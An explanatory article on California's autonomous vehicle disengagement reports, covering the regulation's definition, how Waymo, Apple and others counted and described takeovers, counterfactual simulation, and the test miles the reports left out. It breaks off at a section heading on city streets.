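# California's Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Reports and Why They Misled as a Measure of Safety

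## What California required companies to report

California required companies that tested self-driving cars on the state's public roads to file yearly disengagement reports with its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Each company reported how many miles its cars had driven themselves and listed every disengagement, meaning each time the self-driving system handed back control, or a human took it, because something had failed or safety required it. The DMV received the first reports in January 2016. On 28 April 2026, it adopted new rules that ended them.

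Waymo, the self-driving company of Google's parent Alphabet, filed a typical and much-quoted report for the twelve months to 30 November 2018. It listed about 1.27 million miles in autonomous mode and 114 disengagements. Readers divided one by the other to get a disengagement roughly every 11,000 miles, or 0.09 per 1,000 miles, and that ratio became the headline figure. Most of the other filings allowed the same calculation. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019) counted 48 reports that year, covering more than 2 million miles, up from about 500,000 the year before.

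The regulation never called for a ratio. It called for the two ingredients, and it defined one of them rather loosely.

### From Senate Bill 1298 to the 2026 rules

The reports go back to Senate Bill 1298, which the California legislature passed in 2012. The bill required the California DMV to write regulations for the safe operation of autonomous vehicles on public roads, with or without a driver inside, according to the department's March 2017 *Initial Statement of Reasons* (the document in which a California agency justifies each clause of a proposed rule). The DMV began with the easier half, testing with a human in the driver's seat, and those rules took effect in September 2014.

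Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprinted the rules in full. A company had to keep data on disengagements from the day it received its testing permit and send the DMV a summary by 1 January each year. The reporting year ran from 1 December to 30 November, but a company's first report covered the period from the date of its permit to 30 November of the following year. As a result, the rule took effect in September 2014 but no reports appeared until January 2016. In February 2024, the DMV said in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* that two companies with permits from 2023 would first report in January 2025. A new company's first report could therefore cover close to two years of driving, while reports filed at the same time by established companies covered one.

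By March 2017, 23 manufacturers were testing with drivers, and some had built systems that could operate without one. The DMV drafted rules for driverless testing that also changed the disengagement report. The new items included whether each disengagement was safety-related or part of a planned test, and what type of incident the driver had prevented by taking over.

California's DMV dropped both of those items from the draft form. In October 2017, its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2017) explained that the department did not require companies to report planned disengagements, so it had no use for a label that marked them. Commenters had objected that the item on pre-empted incidents would make companies speculate about events that never happened. The objection is fair, but this was the only item on the draft form that bore directly on whether a takeover had prevented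 anything. Without it, readers had only the company's description of the cause to go on.

Under the same revision, companies no longer had to provide two things required by the 2014 rule: a month-by-month summary of disengagements, and the time between the car's alert and the driver's taking control. The DMV thought this time was hard to measure when the driver had started the disengagement and there might have been no alert. It also introduced a standard form, OL 311R, because two rounds of filings had persuaded it that a common format would help both the companies and the department. The DMV dates the amended reporting rule to 2018.

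In April 2025, California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed keeping the disengagement reports but making them monthly and giving companies a fixed set of categories. By December, after the industry argued that disengagements had no clear link to safety, the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* proposed replacing the reports with narrower ones on system failures. The final version, which the DMV announced on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also covers stopped vehicles and hard braking.

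The disengagement rule has appeared under three section numbers in Title 13 of the state's code of regulations. It was section 227.46 in 2014. The 2017 redraft moved it to 227.50, where it remained in September 2024. The April 2025 proposal renumbered it 227.56, and in early 2026 the DMV used that draft number for the existing requirement it was about to replace. In the final text, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, section 227.50 covers hearings for companies that have lost a permit, and 227.56 covers system failures. The correct citation for the rule as companies knew it from 2018 on is therefore 227.50, and 227.56 refers to that rule only in documents from the 2025–26 rulemaking.

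### The legal definition

The core of the definition did not change between 2014 and 2026. In the September 2024 version of the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement is a switch out of autonomous mode for one of two reasons. Either "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected", or the test driver has to take manual control at once to keep the vehicle operating safely. For cars with nobody at the wheel, the DMV later added deactivations required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

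Under this wording, many ordinary switches out of autonomous mode are not disengagements. A driver who takes the wheel at the end of a shift, or to pull into a depot that the software has no map of, meets neither condition. The first condition sounds factual, but the text does not specify how serious a fault must be to count as a failure. The second depends on someone judging whether safety required the takeover or the driver was merely being careful. The regulation provides no test for this, such as a threshold of distance or braking force.

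The DMV has described the rule in different ways. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, a press release of 20 February 2026, referred to a safety driver taking control because of a technology failure "or other concern", which is wider than the legal text. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) went further and described the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. That is hard to reconcile with the wording of section 227.50. It may reflect how the department had come to see the filings, but a company that read the regulation literally had good grounds for leaving out routine deactivations.

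### What was in a filing

The table sets the items in the 2014 rule beside those in the later version.

| Item | 2014 rule (section 227.46) | Rule as of 2024 (section 227.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous miles on public roads, for each vehicle and month | Yes | Yes |
| Monthly totals of disengagements | Yes | No |
| Type of road: interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility | Yes | Yes |
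| Facts that caused the disengagement, such as weather, road surface, construction, emergencies or collisions | Yes | Yes, in language a non-technical person can follow |
| Who or what initiated it: the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger | No | Yes |
| Whether the car could operate without a driver, and whether it had one at the time | No | Yes |
| Whether it came from a planned test | Yes | No |
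| Time from the alert to manual control | Yes | No |

The regulation's own list does not include the date of each disengagement, but the filings do, because the form that the regulation incorporates by reference has a column for it. For "location", a company had to name only the kind of road, not the street or coordinates. Companies reported miles by vehicle and month but not by kind of road, so a reader could learn that a given disengagement happened on a freeway but could not calculate a company's rate of disengagements per freeway mile.

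The stated cause was the most informative part of a filing but also the least uniform, because each company wrote its own. Companies had to use plain language, but they did not have to describe the same kind of event in the same terms. In April 2025, the DMV tried to correct this by proposing fixed categories.

The 2014 rules required companies to file a separate report within ten days when a crash involving a test vehicle caused injury, death or property damage. These crashes did not necessarily involve a disengagement, and a car could disengage hundreds of times without crashing.

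### Test drivers, permits and levels of automation

For most of the reports' history, the test driver, also called a safety driver, made the judgment about safety. Under the 2014 rules this was an employee, contractor or other designee of the company, who sat in the driver's seat and either drove or actively monitored the car, ready to take over at any moment. The DMV required three years with a licence, no at-fault crash that had injured or killed anyone, and no conviction for drunk or drugged driving in the previous ten years. The company had to train its drivers on the limits of its system and in defensive driving, including practice at recovering from hazardous situations, and send the DMV an outline of the course. The rules did not specify when a driver should step in, and companies were free to teach drivers to take over early or to wait.

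Companies received permission to operate autonomous vehicles in stages. A testing permit allowed a company to run its cars on public roads with a test driver aboard, and a separate driverless testing permit, part of the rules the DMV drafted in 2017, allowed it to test without one. A deployment permit let the public use the vehicles. A company that runs a robotaxi service must also meet the requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission, and Inside Global Tech noted that the 2026 rules do not change those requirements. The 2026 rules require a company to go through the stages in order and complete at least 50,000 test miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

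Only the two testing permits required companies to report disengagements. In February 2024, 38 companies had a permit to test with a driver, six had a permit to test without one, and three had permission to deploy.

A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it to work in, such as certain areas, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Each company chooses its own. One company might test on dry suburban streets by day and another in the middle of San Francisco at night, and both would report on the same form.

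SAE International, an engineering body, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. Up to level 2, the system helps with steering and speed, but the human is still the driver and must watch the road throughout. From level 3 up, the system does all the driving within its design domain, meaning the conditions it is designed to operate in. At level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system signals. A level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without that help, and a level 5 system has no restricted domain. California's testing rules apply from level 3 up, and a driverless permit requires level 4 or 5.

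A test car with a watchful human behind the wheel looks much like a level 2 car in use. The legal difference is what the company is building. Under the 2026 text, the rules explicitly cover a vehicle designed with the goal of reaching level 3 or above, even when a person monitors it. Earlier versions similarly treated the supervising driver as part of the test rather than as evidence of a lower level.

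### The DMV's purpose and its warning

In the 2025 statement of reasons, the department called disengagement reporting a data point that could show what difficulties a system was having with its surroundings. It used the reports to open conversations with companies about development and repairs, and it intended to use them as a summary of past testing when a company applied for driverless testing. The reports therefore had some part in permit decisions, as background to an application, but the regulation set no maximum number of disengagements.

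The DMV enforced the reporting requirement. For the period from December 2022 to November 2023, eighteen permit holders reported that they had not tested on California's public roads, and the DMV moved to suspend one company that had not filed a report.

When it released the figures in 2024, the DMV also warned that the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another", or to support broad conclusions about what the technology could do. In its February 2026 release, it again said that the reports offered insight into each permit holder's operations and were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports for the last full reporting year, 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025, covered more than 9 million miles of test driving. That total excluded simulation, private tracks, other states and all driving under a deployment permit.

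The warning fits the way the department worked. An official who finds a cluster of disengagements near construction sites in one company's filing can call the company and ask about them, even if a rival would not have counted the same events. But a reader who compares 48 filings needs the companies to have counted the same way.

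## How a driver taking control became a reported disengagement

A test car's computer can record when autonomous mode switched off. Whether safety required the driver to switch it off is a judgment, and California left that judgment to the company testing the car.

Suppose a test car comes up behind a double-parked van, with a cyclist close behind in the next lane. The driver isn't sure the software has detected the cyclist, so she takes the wheel and steers around the van. Nobody brakes hard and nothing else happens. One company would report this to the DMV as a disengagement, another would leave it out, and both could defend their reading of the rule.

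### From the road to the form

In this example the driver acted first, but often the software does. Waymo (2016) explained that its cars ran thousands of checks on themselves every second. If a check found a fault, such as a broken wire between the main and backup driving systems or odd GPS readings, the car alerted the driver with a distinct sound and light and immediately handed over control. Waymo decided how sensitive these checks were and said it had set them conservatively.

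Many such handovers are harmless. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, wrote in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) that modern software constantly tests itself and, when a test fails, usually logs a warning or passes the problem to code that deals with it. A team testing on public roads prefers to disengage anyway, as a precaution. Two companies with identical software could therefore report different numbers of failures because one had set its software to disengage sooner. One company's numbers could also change from year to year, because the threshold for an automatic disengagement may change, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) pointed out.

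Waymo told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt about safety, and also to make the ride more comfortable or to keep traffic flowing. Kyle Vogt, co-founder and chief technology officer of General Motors' self-driving company Cruise, said that its drivers sometimes took over out of caution or as a courtesy to other motorists, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. A driver who takes over to let a bus through is not responding to a danger, but the reason for the takeover is harder to determine if the car was also hesitating and annoying the drivers behind it.

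Waymo's cars automatically saved the circumstances leading up to each takeover and flagged them for engineers, who reviewed them alongside the driver's feedback. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) describes an in-house application at the chipmaker Nvidia that blocked the car from returning to autonomous mode until someone on board had completed a survey about the reasons for the disengagement and how uncomfortable the manoeuvre had been. Nvidia's staff completed the survey for every disengagement, and the paper counts any driver interference with lane keeping or cruise control as one. This is much broader than California's definition, but it makes sense for engineers who want to learn from every intervention.

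The company then has to cut this internal log down to what the state requires. In the cyclist example, a reviewer may find that the software had tracked the bicycle all along and was about to wait. The company can then leave out the takeover as unnecessary, or report it because the driver, with a second or two to decide, reasonably thought that safety required her to act. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* noted that some manufacturers chose not to report manual disengagements they considered unnecessary. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation study of the 2022 and 2023 filings, noted that each company had its own definition of a reportable takeover. Companies still reported many precautionary takeovers to the DMV. Drivers initiated about 86% of the disengagements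 in those two years, in many cases because they had been told to disengage if they had any doubt.

Companies also had to decide how to treat planned tests, such as when engineers cut off a sensor on purpose to check that the car hands over control properly. In 2016, when the rule still required companies to label such events, Waymo wrote that all its reported disengagements had "occurred during planned testing". That is true of nearly any mile a test car drives, so it does not separate staged handovers from real ones.

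For each disengagement it reports, the company fills in one row of the California DMV's form, *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020). The form has no column for severity and no place to enter how many switches out of autonomous mode the company left out. A low total can therefore come from a car that seldom needs help or from a company that reports few of the times its car needed it.

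### Google's objections in 2014

Companies had this much discretion because of a compromise. While the DMV was drafting the first testing rules, Google asked it to delete the disengagement requirement, according to correspondence that Quartz obtained under freedom-of-information law. Ron Medford, the safety director of Google's self-driving car programme, wrote that the data did "not provide an effective barometer of vehicle safety", because most disengagements during testing happened for benign reasons and not to avoid an accident.

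He also told the DMV that adding new features could increase the number of disengagements even when the car became safer overall. A car that cannot handle construction zones, for example, routinely hands control to its driver at every one. Once engineers teach it to drive through them, it will get most of them right, but the driver will have to step in when it gets one wrong, which is a kind of takeover the old version never produced.

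Medford also argued that collecting the data would burden companies, that reading it would burden a department without the engineering expertise to interpret it, and that publishing it could reveal secrets to competitors. He warned that test drivers "may feel pressure to reduce the number of disengagements", which would be dangerous if it made them hesitate to take control. Google had an obvious commercial interest in keeping its failures private, and in the same correspondence it asked not to have to report minor accidents that happened while a human was driving. Still, the arguments about benign events and new features do not depend on Google's motives. General Motors, Chrysler, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz also questioned the need to report every time a human took control.

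The DMV kept the requirement but limited it to technology failures and takeovers needed for safety. Its reason, as Waymo later quoted it, was to make sure that companies were not reporting "each common or routine disengagement". The change addressed much of the complaint about burden, but not Medford's warning that the count was a poor measure of safety. It also left companies to decide which disengagements were routine. A rule covering every switch out of autonomous mode would have produced a huge and mostly uninteresting total, but outsiders could have known what it included.

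### Several scores from Google's first report

Google filed its first report by the January 2016 deadline. The report covered September 2014 to November 2015, when Google's cars drove 424,331 miles in autonomous mode on California's public roads. The software detected a failure and handed control to the driver 272 times. Drivers took control for safety reasons another 69 times, for a total of 341 disengagements.

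Korosec (2016) reported in *Humans Saved Google’s Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents* that Google also replayed the 69 driver takeovers in its simulator, which the rule did not require. It found that in 13 of them the car would have made contact with something if the driver had not acted. Google judged that its own software would have been at fault in ten of the 13, and two of the 13 involved traffic cones.

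Dividing the same mileage by each of these counts gives very different results.

| Events counted in Google's first report | Number | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| All reported disengagements | 341 | 1,244 |
| Failures detected by the software | 272 | 1,560 |
| Driver takeovers for safety | 69 | 6,150 |
| Driver takeovers that would have ended in contact, by Google's simulation | 13 | 32,641 |

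The last score is 26 times better than the first, though the cars, roads and drivers are the same. Only the first is the rate of disengagements as the regulation defined them. The last seems closer to what a passenger or pedestrian would want to know, but all 13 contacts come from the 69 takeovers that drivers began themselves. In the 272 failures, the software alerted the driver, who responded in 0.84 seconds on average. The 13 exclude any contact that would have followed those failures if the driver had not responded, so 32,641 miles is not an estimate of how far the car could have gone alone before hitting something.

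Detected failures became less frequent during the period, going from one every 785 miles at the end of 2014 to one every 5,318 a year later. Chris Urmson, then the project's director, wrote that only five of the 13 simulated contacts happened in 2015, when the cars drove about 370,000 miles, so the other eight happened in the first 54,000 or so. He expected the rate to keep falling but cautioned that the number might rise as Google introduced the car to more complex environments, such as denser streets or bad weather. Medford had told the DMV much the same before the rule took effect.

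Other companies' first filings varied widely. *Google Gives Safety Report for Self-Driving Cars to Calif. DMV* (Vijayan, 2016) lists 967 disengagements for one Mercedes-Benz car in about 1,300 miles and 106 for four Nissan cars in about 1,485. Tesla reported none and did not give its mileage. Google's software may well have been much better than Mercedes' at the time, but one disengagement every 1.3 miles could also come from drivers told to take over early, or from a company that reported everything in its log. The counts do not show how much each factor contributed.

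### Counterfactual simulation

Google identified its 13 contacts through counterfactual simulation, which replays a takeover in software to estimate what the car would have done if the human had not intervened. Engineers start with the car's recording of the scene, remove the driver's steering and braking, and let the self-driving software continue from that moment to see where the car ends up relative to everything around it. Waymo wrote in 2016 that its simulator could also create thousands of variations on an event by slightly changing the timing, speed and angle of its own car's and other road users' movements.

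A replay of what the car would have done is more informative than the driver's decision alone, since a good test driver acts before knowing how the situation would have turned out. Templeton thought it important that other companies run such replays, as Waymo did. In his account, a replay could show that the driver had worried needlessly, that another motorist had caused a tricky situation, or that the car would have done something undesirable but harmless. It could also show that the car would have made a dangerous mistake that happened to have no consequences, such as drifting out of the lane when nobody was there, or that it would have hit something, with results ranging from no damage to a death.

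But the answer depends on several things that the company supplies. Once the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, the recording no longer shows how anyone else would have reacted, so engineers have to model it. The car may pull out in front of the cyclist without contact if they model her as alert and quick to brake, but it hits her if they model her as riding on at the same speed. They also need to know where she was, which they learn largely from the sensors on the car whose perception is in question. Finally, the company has to decide how bad a result must be to matter, including whether a near miss counts. If an event ends in contact in 40 of a thousand variations, the company needs a cut-off to turn that into a yes or a no, and Waymo's description of its method does not include one.

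Waymo's simulations may have been right, but outsiders could not check them, because the recording, the driving software and the simulator all belonged to the company whose record was at stake. This mattered more once the simulator helped to decide what the company reported. In Google's first filing, the 13 contacts added information about takeovers that the company had reported anyway. Khan and colleagues later described Waymo as simulating what would have happened after each disengagement and disregarding those in which nothing bad would have followed. Takeovers dropped in this way do not appear in the state's data.

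A university field test gives a rare view of this sort of review from outside the industry. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous*, drove a Volkswagen van with open-source driving software for 236 kilometres over four days in September 2025. The safety driver or a remote operator took control 30 times. An expert then went through the recordings and sorted each event into one of five classes:

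- a critical safety failure, where an accident was highly probable without the takeover
- a precautionary takeover, where the car was misbehaving but would probably have recovered
- a takeover that prevented only a traffic violation
- a deadlock, where the car had stopped safely but could not find a way to continue
- an unnecessary takeover, where the car was driving safely and legally.

Six of the 30 takeovers were unnecessary. Excluding them would have raised the distance per takeover from 7.9 to 9.8 kilometres. Five of the six happened as the van approached an object it had already detected. The paper attributes them to a lack of trust, but the driver had some reason not to trust the software, and a careful driver can be right to take over even if it later proves unnecessary. Eight other takeovers came after the software lost track of an object that was still there. In one case, it lost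 track of a bus directly ahead and began to accelerate.

Seegert and colleagues acknowledged that their classes were subjective and that they had worked from the recordings without asking the drivers why they took over. Their paper also shows how loosely people read the California rule. They cite the regulation for a definition that covers any unplanned takeover that changes the car's steering or speed, including deadlocks. It is doubtful that the regulation's actual wording requires a driver to report taking over a car that is stuck but waiting safely behind a parked van.

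### Handovers that Waymo did not class as failures

Waymo's filing for the year to 30 November 2016 listed 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles. The rate had fallen from 0.80 to 0.20 per 1,000 miles.

Almost all of the fall came from detected failures, which dropped from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles. Driver takeovers for safety fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. The improvement in the overall rate therefore depended heavily on what Waymo meant by a failure. The first half of the legal definition requires only that "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected". Waymo interpreted this as an issue that "may affect the safe operation of the vehicle", which added a condition about safety.

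Waymo reported only 124 disengagements, though it wrote in the same filing that its cars or drivers switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year. It described the vast majority of these switches as routine. In a footnote, it explained that its cars handed over control during testing on "many other occasions that are not 'failures'" of the technology, because it monitored the software closely while calibrating it and alerted drivers and engineers to minor anomalies.

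The DMV had wanted companies to leave out routine events, so Waymo was following the department's stated intention. There is no sign that Waymo changed how it distinguished failures from minor anomalies from one year to the next, and much of the drop was probably real. But Waymo acknowledged that it made this distinction itself, and it did not report how many handovers it left out. If engineers had reclassified a common sensor warning as minor in the spring of 2016, the published rate would have improved just as if they had repaired the sensor.

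### Apple's two counting rules

Apple changed its reporting rule partway through its first report and disclosed the change. In a 2017 letter to the DMV about the draft regulations, it had argued that companies should not have to report certain events, including system errors that did not affect safe operation, planned tests, the end of an experiment and discretionary disengagements by the safety driver, such as when another vehicle seemed to be approaching too fast. Apple and other commenters also opposed the draft item on prevented incidents, which Apple said called for "speculation about future events that have not occurred".

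Apple's first disengagement report covered 14 April 2017 to 30 November 2018. Jamie Waydo, who ran Apple's autonomous systems engineering, explained the numbers in a covering letter quoted by AppleInsider. Waydo wrote that the system could not yet handle all conditions, and that drivers had to take over whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities, such as a construction zone, an approaching emergency vehicle or an unexpected object in the road. Apple called these events manual takeovers. It called the rest software disengagements, in which the system found a problem with its own perception, motion planning, vehicle controls or internal communications.

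Through June 2018, Apple reported every manual takeover and every software disengagement, including many that its 2017 list would have left out. It counted 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 software disengagements in 24,604 miles, or roughly one event every 1,700 feet. From July it reported only what it called "important disengagements", meaning those that might have led to a safety-related event or a violation of the rules of the road. It reported 28 of these in 56,135 miles, including two in which another motorist had struck Apple's car.

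*Self-Driving Test Miles Zoom In California* (Bigelow, 2019) gave the totals for Apple's whole report as 76,585 disengagements in 80,739 miles, which works out to 949 per 1,000 miles. The rate that put Apple last in press rankings was 871.65. The two probably differ because they cover different periods. The Drive described the ranking data as running from December 2017 to November 2018, the DMV's normal reporting year, while Apple's letter went back to April 2017. If both rates are right, the months missing from the ranking contained at least 6,200 disengagements, which is quite possible given how Apple was counting at the time.

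| Period | What Apple counted | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | All takeovers and software disengagements | 3,112 | 0.32 |
| July to November 2018 | "Important disengagements" only | 0.50 | 2,005 |
| April 2017 to November 2018 | Both rules combined | 949 | 1.05 |
| December 2017 to November 2018 | Both rules combined, as published in rankings | 871.65 | 1.15 |

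The two combined rates mix results from two reporting rules, so they do not describe Apple's cars under either one. In the full report, all but 28 of the disengagements come from before July 2018, but about 70% of the miles come from after that. If Apple had driven more in the autumn, the combined rate would have looked even better, because more miles would have fallen under the narrower rule.

The rate fell by a factor of about 6,200 between the first period and the second. The driving could not plausibly have improved that much from one month to the next, but better driving may explain some of the fall, since Apple was developing the software throughout. Working out how much would require either the number of important disengagements before July or the number of all disengagements afterwards, and the letter included neither. Apple's cars also drove over six times as many miles a month in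 the second period, so the roads and tasks may have changed as well.

Deciding that a takeover "might have resulted" in a safety-related event, as the new category required, involves the same speculation about hypothetical events that Apple had objected to in 2017. The category also seems narrower than the regulation, which covers a detected failure of the technology whether or not it could have led to an accident. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) observed that there was no standard for reporting disengagements, and that Apple would rank much better if other companies used thresholds similar to its new one. That is true, but a reader would need to know the other companies' thresholds to tell whether this was the case.

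### Stock phrases in place of causes

A company could explain its judgment only in the form's description of the cause, and few did. Automotive Fleet compared the 2018 filings and found that Waymo attributed many disengagements to an "unwanted maneuver of the vehicle that was undesirable under the circumstances", while Apple gave causes such as "manual takeover" and "controls". *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing autonomous vehicle data with the public, calls Waymo's phrase too vague to use for analysis. If the phrase were used for the takeover beside the van, a reader would not know that there had been a cyclist.

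Waymo sorted the 124 events in its 2016 filing by cause. It attributed 51 to a "software discrepancy", 30 to an unwanted manoeuvre and 20 to a "perception discrepancy", meaning that the car had misread its surroundings. Only five involved weather, construction or emergency vehicles, which are among the causes the regulation names.

In 2022 and 2023, companies filed 14,778 disengagements with the DMV. Khan and colleagues found only 542 distinct descriptions among them, about 4%, because companies reused the same sentences. Bosch, a newcomer, wrote 137 of the 304 distinct descriptions for 2023. Apple alone accounted for about 73% of disengagements in 2022 and 49% in 2023, so any industry-wide breakdown of causes mostly reflected how Apple worded its reports. Planning errors fell from 30% of disengagements to 9% in one year, while errors in predicting what other road users would do rose from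 19% to 30%. Khan and colleagues attributed such swings to companies joining and leaving, and to changes in companies' systems, their driving, and how they described events.

Some filings were useless for studying causes. Khan and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which Boggs and colleagues collected 159,840 disengagements from September 2014 to November 2018. About 147,000 of these came from two companies that labelled every takeover by a driver "operator takeover", and had to be discarded. Further exclusions left 5,731, less than 4% of the original total. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 and found that the descriptions were often ambiguous and that their level of detail varied by company. The researchers turned to public videos of road tests, where they could see what the car did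 and judge for themselves how serious it was.

Inconsistent reporting drew complaints throughout the life of the reports. *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018) drew on the early filings to identify several shortcomings in the regulations, and *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) still found that companies' differing practices limited direct comparison. In 2019, two California motoring clubs affiliated with the AAA asked the DMV to give companies more direction, for example by setting categories of causes, so that the public could follow the data over time and compare manufacturers. The DMV replied that its reporting form already provided this, but the form had only an open box for the cause.

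## Which miles were counted and where they were driven

In the mileage totals, a mile on an empty freeway counted the same as a mile through the middle of San Francisco at rush hour. The totals also left out much of the driving that companies did to develop their cars. Miles still seem easier to count than disengagements, because a test car's computer logs how far it drove in autonomous mode, and two engineers reading the same log should get the same number.

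Exposure is the amount and kind of driving in which an event could have happened. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that exposure is part of an evaluator's claim, and that correcting for it afterwards is too late. On this view, a disengagement rate describes a system together with the roads and tests its company chose for it.

### Driving that never entered the total

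The reported miles excluded driving on private roads or test tracks, in other states, in simulation, with systems below level 3, or under a deployment permit. The California DMV noted these exclusions when it published the figures.

Waymo did most of its 2017 testing outside California. Its test miles in the state fell from 635,868 in 2016 to 352,545 in 2017, which pulled the state total down from 656,503 to 507,126 even though more companies were testing. But Bigelow (2018), in *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, reported that Waymo had stepped up testing in Phoenix, Arizona, and elsewhere, and that it drove nearly two million autonomous miles nationwide that year. Its California filing therefore covered less than a fifth of its driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) described collisions over more than 6.1 million miles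 in the company's driverless service area in Arizona, and California's reports included none of those miles.

Leaving out miles driven in other states can bias a company's disengagement rate in either direction. If a company carries passengers in Arizona with its mature software and tests experimental versions near its engineers in California, the California rate makes its software look worse than it is. The rate looks too good if the company runs its riskier tests in a state that publishes nothing. Claims Journal (2018) noted that some states had attracted companies by not requiring such disclosures.

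Companies use test tracks and simulators to find faults before the car reaches the street. Waymo (2022) described preparing a new generation of its system for San Francisco with computer simulation, structured tests on closed courses and driving on real roads. Only the driving on real roads could produce reportable miles or disengagements. A company that fixes most of its faults in simulation will have a lower disengagement rate on the road, and in a sense it deserves one, since those faults are gone. But its filing could look the same as one from a company that had done almost no testing on tracks or in simulation and had driven a few thousand easy miles.

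Tesla is the best-known company largely missing from the reports. It sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to supervise throughout. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) found that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, and only 562 since 2016.

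Tesla held a testing permit, so it had to file a report. In its letter for 2018, it said it had not tested any vehicles in autonomous mode on California's public roads, according to Electrek's *Tesla reports no autonomous miles in California again*. For 2019, it reported a single run over surface streets and highways with no disengagements. Electrek wrote that Tesla said it mainly tested in "shadow mode", in which the software runs in customers' cars without controlling them, and at locations other than California's public roads. The letter also listed simulation and test-track driving, but the filing was not meant to cover any of these kinds of testing.

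The more contentious exclusion was the software that did control customers' cars. Tesla asked the DMV to exempt the test version, FSD Beta, from the reporting rules because a human had to supervise it at all times, which made it a level 2 system. The DMV agreed, but after pressure from a state senator it said it was "revisiting" the decision, Electrek reported. Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022) quotes the department's reasons, which included recent software updates, videos of dangerous use and open federal investigations. If the department had classed the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to report disengagements and all crashes on public roads.

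Templeton (2022), in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, thought the exemption had become a loophole. He pointed out that nearly every other company's test cars also needed full-time supervision, and that the DMV had rejected the same argument from Uber because what mattered was the kind of car a company was trying to build. From videos and his own use of the software, he guessed that Tesla's miles per intervention would be among the worse figures in the state. He conceded that nobody could tell which of its customers' interventions were necessary. Adding Tesla's customers to the data would have added a great many miles and made the count of disengagements even less reliable.

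### The fall in test miles in 2024

Companies reported a record 9.1 million test miles for the year to November 2023 and half as many for the following year. The table combines the California DMV's figures for the first year with those in its *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

| Reporting year | Miles with a test driver | Driverless test miles | Total |
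|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to November 2023 | 5,801,069 | 3,267,792 | 9,068,861 |
| December 2023 to November 2024 | 3,945,171 | 552,895 | 4,498,066 |
| Change | −32% | −83% | −50% |

Reported testing miles fell, but autonomous driving had not become rarer. The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), from San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), attributes the fall to a likely further shift by Waymo from testing to deployment. Miles driven under Waymo's deployment permit were not counted, even if the same car had previously driven the same street under its testing permit. The steep drop in driverless testing fits this explanation, because the cars a company moves into public robotaxi service are those that already run without a driver.

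The change between the 2023 and 2024 totals may also reflect Cruise's absence. Cruise lost its permits for driverless testing and deployment in late 2023, after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco that October. The 2023 total therefore includes most of a year of Cruise's driverless testing, while the 2024 total includes none. Both factors probably contributed, but the statewide totals don't separate their effects.

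In the meantime, passenger service grew quickly. SFCTA cites state figures showing that robotaxi trips in San Francisco rose from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024. The reported test total returned to more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, but by then it was small beside the driving that the reports left out. Waymo counted 91.4 million miles without a human driver in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles through December 2025. By June 2026, Waymo had raised that to 149.5 million. The 58 million miles it added in those six months are over six times what all companies together reported as testing in the whole year to November 2025. (The DMV's plans for the 2026 rules included mileage reports for deployed vehicles.)

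This exclusion can distort the rate as well as the total. A company moves the driving it trusts most, on familiar streets, to a deployment permit. It continues to test new areas, new vehicles and unfinished software under the testing permit. Its disengagement rate could therefore get worse in the same year its cars became good enough for the public.

Driverless test miles also complicate comparisons, because fewer kinds of event can interrupt them. Templeton explained that a driverless car disengages only when a remote operator orders it to stop or the software reports a fault. Cautious test drivers started most of the disengagements in the state's data, and driverless cars don't carry them. Cruise reported about 6,400 driverless miles for 2021 with no disengagements. Driverless miles fell from 36% of the state's total in 2023 to 12% in 2024, so an industry-wide disengagement rate would have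 changed between those years even if every car had driven exactly as before. The California Code of Regulations required a company that filed one report for both permits to make clear which disengagements occurred under each, and anyone comparing companies would have had to keep the two separate.

### City streets and new service areas

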